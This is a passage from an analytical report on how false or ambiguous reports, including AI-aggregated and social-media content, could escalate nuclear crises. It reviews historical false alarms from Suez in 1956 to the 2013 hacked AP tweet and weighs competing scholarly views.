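Jervis proposed in an earlier paper, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), that people's existing beliefs affect how they read evidence more strongly when the evidence is ambiguous. A post that reads "Explosions near the port" is very ambiguous, so a watch officer who expects an attack will tend to read it as a report of one. The same post might have made no impression a month before the crisis.

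But a misperception that comes before a war did not necessarily cause it. Jervis pointed out that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him earlier. Correcting their mistake would have changed the date of the war and perhaps its length. The same objection applies to claims that a false report nearly started a war, because the two governments may have been close to fighting for other reasons.

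The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the opposite failure in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She used "signal" for a clue that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it. The Americans had a great deal of information about Japan in late 1941. According to a CIA review of her book, they had accurately listed the British and Dutch targets of a Japanese attack on 30 November or 7 December, but none of the last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor. She wrote that sorting relevant signals from irrelevant ones is "much easier after the event".

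Collecting more material adds noise along with signals, so an aggregator helps only if it filters well. A planted report is harder to filter than ordinary noise because somebody has designed it to look like a signal. Deciding when to warn is also hard. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, describes an analyst who has seen a few signals and can either alert the decision maker now or wait to learn more. The right choice depends partly on whether the signals are independent and how fast the crisis is moving, and a vendor can't know either of these when it sets an alert threshold.

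### The newer arguments

Since 2018 several writers have applied these ideas to social media and AI. The Hoover Institution's volume *Three Tweets to Midnight* is mostly about political pressure. In its opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) describe how manipulated information could spread online and lead groups of citizens to demand action. Their leader hears conflicting accounts from officials and supporters, struggles to tell which are true, and may then do nothing or act quickly on information nobody has analysed. Another contributor, Kelly Greenhill, adds that rumours can encourage leaders to make public threats, which are then hard to take back.

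Much of this is plausible, but Jablanski and colleagues concede that "the underlying causal mechanisms need additional study". Psychologists have shown that repetition makes a claim seem truer to individuals, but this doesn't show that social media changes public opinion as a whole, since social media may only reveal what people already thought. The final step, from an angry public to a leader's decision about war, is also an assumption.

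Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) reports on an October 2018 workshop about these warning systems, organised with the Nautilus Institute and a Stanford project. Staff at an assessment centre judge signs of a threat and alert the commanders, who decide what to do. A false social media post could affect the staff's judgement or reach the commanders directly on their phones. Combined with unclear sensor data, it might "tip" an assessment from "no attack underway" to "possible attack".

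The organisers assumed that posts matter only "at the margin" and that no commander would launch because of posts alone. They called this a working hypothesis that "may not be sound". Under this cautious assumption, their argument depends on a false post arriving just when the sensor data are unclear. They did not estimate how often that would happen. If it did, there would be little time to trace the post. They estimated that detecting a missile launch, cross-checking it, and briefing the president would take at least 13 minutes, and ordering a response another four to eight. Missiles fired from close range could land in as little as 10 minutes.

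Participants also wrote four crisis scenarios, each with "circuit breakers" that might halt it. Conversations between senior people who already trusted one another helped in all four. In a scenario about Taiwan, with Chinese missiles already in the air, China's first move is to switch off aggressive social media at home, because that is the fastest step it can take.

By 2025, concern had shifted from posts to the software that processes them. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines decision-support systems, which combine sensor data, databases and open-source intelligence for commanders. Such a system might make a mistake, or word a correct finding in a way that suggests hostile intent. An official who is short of time may accept the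 output because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough checking, and so overestimate the threat. Faster operations also leave less time for anyone to notice the error.

Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is better at puzzles, such as where a missile will land, than at mysteries, such as what a foreign government intends. Who caused a reported event, and why, is often a mystery. They also expect the danger to vary by country. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, while China and India usually store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, which would slow a mistaken launch. Their argument depends on officials deferring to the software in a real crisis, and on the faster pace of conventional war carrying over into nuclear decisions.

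Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is more concerned about AI that leaders don't know they are relying on. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. But many of the systems around it will use AI. A language model might write a routine summary that an analyst uses in a broader assessment, and that assessment might then inform nuclear planning. An error in the summary could reach leaders without being labeled as AI-generated, giving them what Shanahan calls "false confidence" in their picture of events. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. No one knows how far errors would spread, and Shanahan says that no current model or simulation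 can capture the whole system in a crisis.

Herbert Lin, who co-wrote the 2020 chapter, brought these concerns together in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. Language models produce misleading material in enormous volumes and take little skill to use, so more people can try to corrupt the information that governments depend on. Extracts in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) describe the next steps. Deepfakes, invented eyewitness accounts and doctored satellite data overload analysts, who have to treat each plausible lead as "potentially meaningful". Decision-makers have to act faster, biases dominate their judgment, and a fake report of an unlikely incident leads to a drastic decision.

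Lin illustrates this with three hypothetical scenarios, which involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, Drollette (2026) says the scenarios show AI shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals nuclear states use to show their intentions.

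A false report would be hard to refute in each of these places, for different reasons. North Korea has no long-range sensors, according to Technology for Global Security, so its first warning of an American attack might come from social media. During a NATO exercise, Russia would see real troops moving, and a false claim that the exercise was cover for an invasion would fit what it saw. Around Taiwan, the United States and China could watch ships by satellite, but pictures alone might not show whether a fleet was rehearsing a blockade or starting one.

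Scenarios can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Lin also asserts that synthetic content often affects early assessments more than traditional intelligence does, and this is the claim that most needs evidence. Because Lin co-wrote both the 2020 chapter and the 2026 essay, the agreement between the two works is not independent support.

### Would commanders believe a post?

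Nuclear commanders have much better sources than social media. Satellites can detect the heat from a missile launch, and radar can then track the missile. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two types of sensor that work on different physical principles must confirm an attack warning, and no number of social media posts can trigger these sensors.

If working sensors detect nothing, that is strong evidence against an attack. Suppose false posts have persuaded an official that the odds of a missile attack are even. If working satellites would miss only one real attack in 100 and they detect nothing, the odds fall to about 1 to 100. An official who trusts the satellites can ignore the posts altogether. Technology for Global Security accepts that relying on classified systems may have protected commanders from false information in the past.

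This argument is convincing for a missile attack on the United States, but it doesn't cover many other kinds of false report. Early-warning satellites can't show who blew up a fuel tank, whether troops are mobilising for war or for an exercise, or whether a foreign leader has just given an order. Few of the nine nuclear states have sensors as good as the American ones. The absence of a launch warning is also reassuring only if the satellite is still transmitting, because one that has stopped may have been attacked.

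Commanders also can't discount public reports unless they can recognise them as public. Fusion, which combines different kinds of sources into one conclusion, makes that harder. If an assessment draws on both public posts and intercepted signals, a reader may take all of it for secret intelligence. People who don't control nuclear weapons can also escalate a crisis. A minister who sends ships to the port, or a base commander who disperses aircraft, acts earlier and on weaker evidence than those who do. The other side's classified sensors may then detect real military movements prompted by a false report.

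### Do people or machines start wars?

Some writers think the fear of AI distracts from the people who decide on war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would hand over the most important decision of a lifetime to a machine, and that autocrats are even less likely to do so than elected politicians. US law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. In a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions. The article also argues that AI has little to add because nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. All sides used AI heavily in the 2026 war with Iran, but nobody has linked the decision to fight to AI.

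On this view, leaders go to war for political reasons and will find a pretext if they want one. A leader who doesn't want war will ask for better evidence before acting on a startling report. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that critics overlook how much AI-assisted analysis resembles existing intelligence work. Human analysts have always made mistakes, and agencies have procedures for catching them.

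The danger from false reports doesn't depend on a machine deciding anything, so it remains even though the arguments above are a good answer to the fear that a computer will launch missiles. In Schelling's example, people make every decision, and they make it rationally. AI Frontiers accepts much of this. It counts misperception among the ways AI makes war between humans more likely, and notes that AI-made fakes have already misled leaders of nuclear powers. It also warns that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. New manoeuvring missiles could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten, so AI Frontiers recommends regulating those weapons and teaching leaders more about AI. Shanahan's labels on machine-written assessments would be compatible with both measures.

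How often false reports change leaders' decisions is still disputed. A false report probably has the most influence on a leader who is frightened and undecided, and the least on one who is set on war. It should also matter whether one person or a group decides, since a group is more likely to include someone who doubts the report. Sources disagree about which is the case in China. SIPRI says that China may require a collective decision to use nuclear weapons, while AI Frontiers says the authority belongs to one man.

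### Can open sources calm a crisis?

In terms of Schelling's example, open sources can lower p as well as raise it. If A accuses B of preparing an attack, B's denial is weak evidence, because a guilty state would deny it too. A commercial satellite picture of B's bombers in their usual parking places is better evidence, especially if it comes from a company in a third country. A's analysts can examine it, and so can allies, journalists and neutral governments. Officials can show it on television without exposing a spy, and a cautious leader may be able to cite it when the public demands retaliation. Anyone considering planting a false report has to expect strangers to debunk it, perhaps within hours.

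Similarly, Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, suggested in February 1960 that observers could help verify during a crisis that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. Schelling liked the idea of keeping people ready to inspect whatever a host country wanted to show them, and thought it would not cost much. Participants at the 2018 workshop imagined a new international body whose only task would be to check events with sensors and send the same data to every side.

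The first objection is that a satellite company may need hours to photograph an airfield, which is too slow to check a report that missiles will land in ten minutes. Corrections also tend to take more resources than the original falsehood and often fail, as Jablanski and colleagues point out. And if doctored satellite images become common, as Lin expects, people will first have to establish that a reassuring image is genuine.

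Accurate information can also make a crisis worse. Jablanski and colleagues imagine the Cuban missile crisis with modern technology. In their scenario, Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, finds the Soviet missiles in commercial images and publishes them on 12 October 1962, four days before President Kennedy learned of the missiles. Kennedy might then have lost the days he had for private discussion before telling the public. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous American options came up early in the crisis and were dropped as the discussions went on.

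Pictures that show where weapons are can also help an enemy destroy them. Schelling saw this problem with observers, and Shanahan warns that AI able to track mobile launchers and submarines would weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate. Such tracking would raise h. If h rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the level of fear needed to justify a first strike would drop from 50% to 10%. But satellite pictures might also lower p by disproving a rumour. Openness is therefore most likely to help when the public can check the claim without learning where the other side's surviving weapons are, and when both governments have a day or more to wait.

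### When a true warning looks fake

Safeguards against false reports also make true ones harder to believe. Schelling's warning systems had this problem, and Technology for Global Security calls a missed attack the "flip side" of a false alarm. In the imaginary alert service described earlier, about ten alerts in eleven were false, so an officer who ignored them all would usually be right but would miss every attack.

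When fakes are common, genuine evidence is less useful even to a careful analyst. In the earlier example, three independent reports, each ten times as likely to appear if the attack was real, raised its probability to 50%. Suppose the reports are videos, and fakes become so common that each video is only twice as likely to appear if the attack was real. Three genuine videos would then raise the odds to only 1 to 125, a probability of less than 1%.

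An attacker could exploit this by releasing crude fakes of an attack every night for a week and then attacking on the eighth night, when the first real posts would look like more fakes. The attacker could also call genuine footage fake, as some users did with the photographs from Tehran. Lin includes diversions of attention in his account of corrupted information, and this would be one of the more damaging kinds.

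Whether it is worse to believe a false report or dismiss a true one depends on the decision. A base commander can close the gates on a weak report because a false alarm does little harm. A mistaken nuclear launch would be a catastrophe, and a president whose submarines would survive an attack can doubt the report for an hour and still be able to retaliate. For a state with a small and exposed arsenal, either mistake could be disastrous, and it may also have the fewest sensors for telling true reports from false ones.

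Officials can take precautions even while they think a report is probably wrong. They can move people into shelters, phone the other government or ask for satellite pictures. These steps are useful if the report is true and give the opponent little reason for alarm if it is false.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could at least partly establish. One is whether public reports are still recognisable as such when they reach military commanders. If assessments keep posts separate from sensor data and give the source of each claim, the sceptics are right that commanders can discount the posts. Shanahan's concern is better founded if software or staff merge the two.

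It also matters how often AI systems get breaking events wrong, and whether different systems report the same false rumours. A system's false-alarm rate means little without the rate at which it misses real events.

Theory can't predict how an officer will react to a machine report that is confident but wrong. SIPRI's argument depends on officers believing too many reports, while the worry about missed attacks depends on their rejecting too many. Officers could differ in this, and one who believes too much could reject too much after training about fakes. Experiments can test how people react, but volunteers in a study don't have the fear for their country that officers could feel in a real crisis.

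The case for openness depends on whether investigators can refute a false claim before a government acts on it, and whether the government then listens. Past crises offer some evidence on both questions, and on whether leaders have ever moved forces because of a false report. Jervis's warning applies to this evidence, because records may show that a government believed a false report and put its forces on alert an hour later, but they will seldom show what it would have done without the report.

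## False alarms in military warning, 1956 to 2018

In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, several reports of military activity in the Middle East together looked like the start of a Soviet attack. British, French and Israeli forces had attacked Egypt, and on 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent London and Paris letters that hinted at rocket strikes, so officials in Washington were watching for a Soviet move. The episode is the closest early parallel to AI aggregation, because people took separate reports as evidence of a single event that had not happened.

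### Suez, 1956

The best-known version is by a physician who campaigned against nuclear weapons. Alan Philips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, writes that four messages reached NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, on the night of 5 November. He also gives an innocent explanation for each:

- Unidentified aircraft were flying over Turkey. They were swans.
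- A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were over Syria. A much smaller number were escorting the Syrian president home from Moscow.
- Someone had shot down a British Canberra bomber over Syria. Mechanical trouble had forced it down.
- The Soviet fleet was passing through the Dardanelles. It was on a routine exercise.

General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that these messages might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

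Parts of this account are wrong. NORAD did not exist until 1957. Enemy fighters did shoot down the Canberra, according to Nicolle (2003), in *Canberra Down!*, but on 6 November, the last day of the war, so the news could not have arrived on the 5th. As for the MiGs, intelligence officers concluded within a few hours that Egypt had flown its own Russian-made planes to Damascus to save them from bombing, according to Time's *The Threat of War*, a report from the period. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 8 November mention the warships only as a Soviet request to send five of them through the straits (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1956).

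The swans do not appear in those minutes. Philips cites no source for them in his entry, although he says that where accounts differed he followed *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 book by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Other writers have since repeated the story in stronger terms. *A Series of Misinterpretations*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says NORAD almost triggered nuclear strikes. Counting that as a second source would be circular reporting.

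The minutes do document a smaller error about the Canberra. Britain was flying secret reconnaissance missions over Syria partly to check reports from an American embassy, according to *The Shoot Down of WH799*, a squadron history. After the plane was shot down, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the council that the loss seemed to prove the Soviets were in Syria, because the Syrian air force could not have hit a target at 45,000 feet. Nicolle writes that British sources likewise assumed that no Arab pilot could have done it and that Soviet or Czech instructors had flown the fighters. The report of the shootdown was true, but the officials had guessed who was responsible. If the embassy's reports were about Soviet activity, as seems likely, they had also helped prompt the flight whose loss then appeared to confirm them.

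A more alarming report came on 7 November, when the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, telephoned Eisenhower to say that two "unmistakably Russian" planes had attacked British air facilities. In *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, Maloney (2026) finds no such attack in the archives, only the lost Canberra and a large unidentified jet that had crossed Cyprus. He calls the written record for that day murky.

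Eisenhower reacted cautiously. On the night of 5 November he wanted "special watchfulness" but no formal alert, according to the Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room* (1956). According to an editorial note in the U.S. State Department's *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone; the Threat of Soviet Intervention*, the next day he approved several steps to improve readiness but refused one for Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. On 8 November he told the council that he thought the Russians would avoid anything that would make America declare war. The State Department's later *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Turkey* described reports of Soviet troops and aircraft in Syria as considerably exaggerated.

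At the end of the month, 72 American bombers flew towards the Arctic, some carrying nuclear weapons without their cores. Maloney describes the flight mainly as a response to real Soviet activity, including a nuclear test and a flight of more than 20 bombers towards the North Pole. So although the records show that officials misread a cluster of reports, they aren't evidence that those reports nearly caused a nuclear war.

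Four odd reports in a few days were also less unusual than they would have been in peacetime, because during a crisis more aircraft fly, more ships move and more people report what they see. Software that compared them with peacetime rates would make Radford's mistake on a larger scale.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) notes that there is no doubt about this attack. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, which had not taken place. American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August, and Congress passed the resolution that President Johnson used to expand the war.

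The fullest study of the error, Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, comes from inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Hanyok reviewed 122 relevant intelligence products, along with watch-centre notes and messages between commands, whereas the agency's official version had relied on 15 products. He found that the North Vietnamese navy spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August and was unsure where the destroyers were.

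The mistake began when analysts misread intercepted messages and warned that Hanoi planned to attack the ships, so the crews had reason to expect boats in the dark. James Stockdale, a navy pilot flying overhead, saw "nothing but black sea and American firepower." Within hours Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, radioed that he doubted many aspects of the reported attack.

The administration's main proof was a translated intercept that looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. Hanyok found that NSA had joined two unrelated messages into one translation, and that a navy listening post in the Philippines had translated the material differently. The decrypted Vietnamese text has disappeared, so nobody can now establish why. Hanyok also found that staff left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of the agency's summaries, including those that showed what the North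 Vietnamese boats were really doing. He attributes this to individuals who wanted to support the Navy's claim and passed on what fitted it, and he does not call it a conspiracy.

Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy, disputed parts of Hanyok's article. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), he called Hanyok's case against the attack "even more convincing" than earlier ones but set out to refute other statements in the article. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). They disagree about how the agency handled the evidence, not about whether the boats were there.

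The first doubts arose within hours, but the record was not corrected for four decades. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in 1964, told senators in 1968 that the intercepts were "unimpeachable". NSA kept to its official version until Hanyok's classified study of 2001, and released that study in 2005 only after a researcher's request and press attention. Some senior officials had resisted releasing it because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq, according to the History News Network.

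It is harder to say what the false report caused, but it explains why the bombing began on 5 August much better than it explains the war. Hanyok finds it difficult to imagine the air strikes without the intercepts, but he also writes that Johnson had wanted the freedom of action that Congress gave him. Jervis's objection applies here too, since Johnson might have found another occasion to act.

### Two kinds of sensor

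Missile warning centres required both satellites and radar to confirm an attack, a safeguard called dual phenomenology that the analysts of 1964 lacked. Natural events that cause a false alarm in one sensor seldom cause one in the other. Philips mentions that early long-range radar once registered the rising moon as an attack, and that staff mistook a burning gas pipeline for a laser aimed at a satellite's heat sensor. A satellite would not register the moon as a rocket engine, and radar would not register a burning pipeline as a missile.

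This protection could be strong. Suppose each system produces one ten-minute false alarm a year. The two alarms overlap only if one starts within ten minutes before or after the other, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600 minutes. If the causes are independent, an overlap should happen about once in 26,000 years.

The rule causes delay because a satellite can detect a launch almost at once, but a radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, which may be many minutes later. The rule also works only if nothing goes wrong between the sensors and the people reading the screens.

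### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado and at three other command centres falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A later posting by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The time of day is uncertain. UPI (2019) gives 3 a.m. and Philips gives 8:50 a.m., a gap too large to be explained by the time difference between Colorado and Washington.

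Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning was convincing because it had the pattern officers expected of an all-out attack, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and because its appearance at several sites seemed to rule out a local fault. But all four displays relied on one source. According to a memorandum to President Carter (National Security Archive, *False Alarm*), NORAD's computers automatically sent warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Officers who telephoned a colleague at another centre would therefore have found the same false warning there.

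The Air Force launched several planes, including the president's airborne command post, which took off without him. Nobody used the hot line to Moscow, which Philips calls "culpable negligence". To check the warning, NORAD staff bypassed their own computer and contacted the early-warning radars, which had reported no missiles. They also confirmed that the satellites were working and had detected none. The emergency conference ended after six minutes.

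The false alarm occurred because test data had entered the live warning system, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. A review board, organised like an aircraft accident inquiry, investigated for four months and ran its last test on 14 February 1980, according to its covering letter (National Security Archive).

The next alarm, on 3 June 1980, was less convincing. At 2:25 a.m., missile counters that normally read "0000" began to show 2s in place of some zeros. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Philips writes that officers soon suspected a fault because the numbers made no sense. A single computer chip was failing at random, and the system's design allowed the fault to cause false warnings at several command posts at once.

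The same thing happened three days later, while engineers were still looking for the cause. Philips says that preparations for retaliation began again, but a memorandum written that day, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), describes a milder response. Some bomber crews started their engines, but the president's airborne command post didn't move and officers dealt with the warning at a lower level than before. They had seen almost identical data on the 3rd, which made the second alarm easier to dismiss and would have done so even if the attack had been real.

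During one of these alarms, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a 3 a.m. call about an incoming attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In a memorandum quoted by Time, Defence Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts but told him there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. He was relying on people to catch the computers' errors. GAO expected new checks on outgoing messages to prevent a repeat of the June alarms, but its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported about four years later that false events had not stopped.

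### The Soviet satellite alarm, 1983

On the night of 25–26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles launched from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had about a quarter of an hour in which his decision could matter. He reported a malfunction to his superiors. He then waited 23 minutes to learn whether he was right, according to *The Nights the World Almost Ended*, a post on the website of MiGFlug, a company that sells fighter-jet flights. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

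MiGFlug mentions that the ground radars detected nothing, but this could not have reassured Petrov much at first, because even real missiles from America would have been below the radars' horizon for the first part of their roughly half-hour flight. He had to decide before the radars could help him. His stated reason was that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he also distrusted the new system.

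Both reasons were sensible, but the first relied on an assumption about what an attack would look like. It would not have exposed NORAD's exercise tape as a false alarm, because the tape showed the kind of attack that officers expected. It might also have led Petrov to dismiss a real strike by a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. His caution is more notable because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very bad.

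### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected an unexpected launch off northern Norway, with an estimated flight time to Moscow of five minutes. Officers informed the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff, and the warning and command centres switched to combat mode. Officials had just enough time to wait for further radar tracking, which showed within five minutes that the rocket would land outside Russia.

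A Norwegian research rocket had caused the alarm. On 16 January, Norway had told 35 countries, including Russia, about the launch. The notice would have prevented the alarm and had apparently reached the Russian defence ministry, but nobody had passed it on to the radar crew.

Writers disagree about how close this incident came to disaster. Philips thinks many of his other cases were dangerous, but says this one could hardly have led to nuclear retaliation because the Cold War was over. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, lists it among 13 incidents of near nuclear use but leaves out the Suez reports of 1956.

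### Hawaii, 2018

Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018 began with a drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency played a recording to staff who were starting their shift. It contained the word "exercise" several times but also the sentence "This is not a drill." According to the Federal Communications Commission, one officer said he heard that sentence but not the word "exercise." At 8:07 a.m. he clicked through a confirmation prompt and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state.

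Officials learned within about three minutes that there had been no launch, because they could check with US Pacific Command, which had sensors to detect one. But Hawaii's emergency management agency had no prepared message for withdrawing an alert. It posted a correction on Twitter at 8:20 and did not send one to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

No American commander was likely to retaliate because of a text message, so this was not a near miss in the sense of 1979 or 1983. It matters here because the false report came from a government, and a foreign government reading it would have had no access to the telephone call that disproved it. (False reports that begin with the public or the press spread differently, and the next section takes them up.)

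### What stopped the alarms

| Case | What people believed | What exposed the error | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Soviet forces were moving into Syria | More intelligence | A few hours for the MiGs |
| Tonkin, 1964 | Boats had attacked two destroyers | A review of all the intercepts | Decades, after doubts within hours |
| NORAD, 1979 | 1,400 missiles were coming | Radars and satellites | 6 minutes |
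| NORAD, 1980 | Missiles were coming | Numbers that made no sense | Minutes |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Five missiles were coming | Petrov's judgement, then waiting | 23 minutes |
| Norway, 1995 | A missile might hit Moscow | Further radar tracking | 5 minutes |
| Hawaii, 2018 | A missile was coming | A call to Pacific Command | 3 minutes for officials, 38 for the public |

Only the 1979 alarm is a clear success for dual phenomenology, and even then people had to check the sensors separately from the computer that displayed their data. In 1980 and 1983 officers rejected the warning because it didn't make sense to them. In 1995 the Russians needed only a few more minutes of data from the same radar. Spare time helped in almost every case, because a leader who has to decide at once can make little use of a second sensor or a sceptical officer.

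At Tonkin, American officials had intercepts as a second kind of source and plenty of time, but they still acted on a false report. The intercepts were not independent confirmation, because analysts interpreted them while believing that an attack was under way. In 1979, by contrast, a radar operator's expectations could not make missiles appear on his screen. The lack of confirming evidence was also less informative at Tonkin. NORAD learned in 1979 that its radars had detected nothing, but the White House did not receive the intercepts that showed the North Vietnamese boats doing something else.

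The stakes also differed, because a mistaken nuclear launch would have destroyed the country that ordered it, while North Vietnam could do little to retaliate against the United States for an air raid. By Schelling's ratio, a government needs less evidence to act when it expects a mistake to do less harm. A real attack two days earlier had also made another seem likely. If these differences explain why the false report led to an air raid and the nuclear alarms did not lead to a launch, a false report today is more likely to lead a strong state to strike a weak one than to cause a nuclear launch.

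### What near misses can prove

The known cases are a poor sample because governments and soldiers mostly record alarms that somebody caught, and people who made mistakes have reasons to keep quiet about them. Philips thinks his list covers only a fraction of the American cases, and that there were perhaps as many on the Soviet side, which are even harder to find. Declassification is still adding to the total. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes an Oregon radar that mistook a space object for a submarine-launched missile on 3 October 1979, five weeks before the exercise tape incident. Almost nothing is public about China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn against treating that lack of information as evidence of safety.

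Many accounts also depend on very few people. The account of Petrov's reasoning comes largely from what he told journalists years later. He may have remembered it perfectly, but nobody can check what he was thinking, and because he turned out to be right, he had little reason to recall being lucky.

Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* that nuclear accidents were nearer than most people believed. In his view, the parts of a complex warning system interact in ways that nobody planned, and safeguards can share a weakness or even cause the accident. Several incidents that Philips describes fit this view well. In November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and all three of its missile-warning radar sites at once, because supposedly independent lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis,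 radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported a missile that would hit near Tampa at 9:02 a.m. The radars that should have revealed the mistake were not operating, and the unit that should have told the operators about the satellite had been reassigned because of the crisis.

Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own cases. They write that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. They recommend giving leaders more time, consulting more people in a crisis and avoiding large exercises when tension is high.

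Other analysts conclude that the safeguards worked. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concludes that the people in charge were nearly always careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Peter Huessy, a defender of America's land-based missiles, takes the same view of the NORAD alarms in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*. He relies on a Senate inquiry into the June alerts, Hart and Goldwater's *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, which he says debunks the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. There were further checks even in 1961 and 1962. In 1961, a bomber in flight reached the radar sites by radio and learned that there had been no attack. In 1962, the predicted impact time in Tampa, 9:02, passed without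 an explosion.

The number of incidents doesn't show how dangerous they were. Philips points out that small risks add up. If each of 20 mishaps had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total would be about 0.2%. The absence of war does little to show which figure is closer to the truth, since even at a 14% risk each time, the world would get through 20 mishaps without war about one time in 20.

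Much of the dispute is about how to classify human judgement. Lewis and colleagues treat Petrov's decision as evidence of luck, because a different officer might have been on duty. Tertrais can count it as evidence of prudence, since careful people are part of the system. It would help to know how other trained officers would have responded to the same screen, which experiments could test at least roughly. It would also help to know whether Petrov's superiors would have launched anything if he had passed on the warning as genuine, but that probably can't be tested.

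The Gulf of Tonkin incident is not on Philips's list or in Lewis and colleagues' table, because nobody came close to using nuclear weapons. Both sides are therefore arguing over cases that exclude the false report with the worst consequences.

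## False public reports in international crises since 2013

A false news story reaches ministers, traders and the public at about the same time, whereas a false radar alarm goes first to a few trained officers. In six cases between 2013 and 2024, traders reacted within minutes, while officials usually checked first. The exceptions were a Pakistani minister who made a nuclear threat in response to one that had been fabricated, and four Arab governments that cut ties with Qatar after hackers published fake remarks attributed to its ruler.

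### The hacked Associated Press account, 2013

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency and posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Within two minutes the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 143 points, or 1%, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. Oil prices also fell, while gold and US government bonds rose, as they often do when investors are frightened. Ten minutes after the tweet, the Dow had recovered all its losses.

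Dataminr, which now sells alerts to the Pentagon, spread the story and then helped to correct it. It sent the story to clients including hedge funds and government agencies, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. At 1:11 p.m., four minutes after the tweet, it sent a second alert saying that the AP account was probably hacked. Its evidence was a tweet from a reporter in the White House basement, who would probably have noticed two explosions. But prices were recovering by then, according to Carrier Management (2013).

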